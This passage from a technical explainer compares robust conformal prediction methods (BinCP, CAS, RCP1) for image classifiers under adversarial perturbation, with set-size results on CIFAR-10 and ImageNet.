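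On clean inputs, the guarantee holds with any number of votes, because new inputs and labeled examples go through the same noisy procedure. Under attack, step 3 requires exact probabilities, which votes only estimate, so BinCP uses lower confidence bounds for the examples and upper bounds for the classes of the new input. It reserves a part η of the allowed miss rate for errors in these bounds. If the allowed miss rate is 10% and η is 1%, calibration may miss only 9%.

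BinCP divides η equally among N + k bounds, for N examples and k classes. But dividing by N + 1 would be enough, because the true label stays in the set as long as its own upper bound is valid. For ImageNet with 200 examples, each bound's error level would then be about six times as large, and the sets would be somewhat smaller.

The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, a 90% target and 2,000 votes per image. CAS is the best earlier method.

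| Radius | CAS | BinCP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 |
| 0.37 | 3.87 | 2.86 |
| 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 |

Earlier methods generally assumed about 10,000 votes. BinCP still produced small sets with about 150 votes, while CAS's sets grew considerably when it had fewer than 2,000. On ImageNet with a 90% target, CAS's sets included every class even with 2,000 votes.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, so its prediction sets can be compared with single-class predictions. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, CERTIFY gave a correct, certified class for 42% of the images. At the same radius, BinCP guarantees that its sets include the correct class 90% of the time, but a typical set contains three or four of the ten classes.

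*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces RCP1, which runs ordinary conformal prediction on one noisy copy of each input, with a stricter coverage target, and does not estimate vote shares. If the true label is in the set with probability β over the noise, an attack can lower that probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ). This function is convex, so the average inclusion rate under attack is at least the function's value at the average β. For a 90% guarantee at r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the user calibrates for 96.3%.

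RCP1's sets are about as small as those of BinCP with 70 to 110 votes. However, under attack, BinCP keeps the true label in the set whenever that label's clean vote share was high enough, while RCP1 guarantees inclusion only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break RCP1's guarantee, so RCP1 needs fresh, unpredictable noise for every query.
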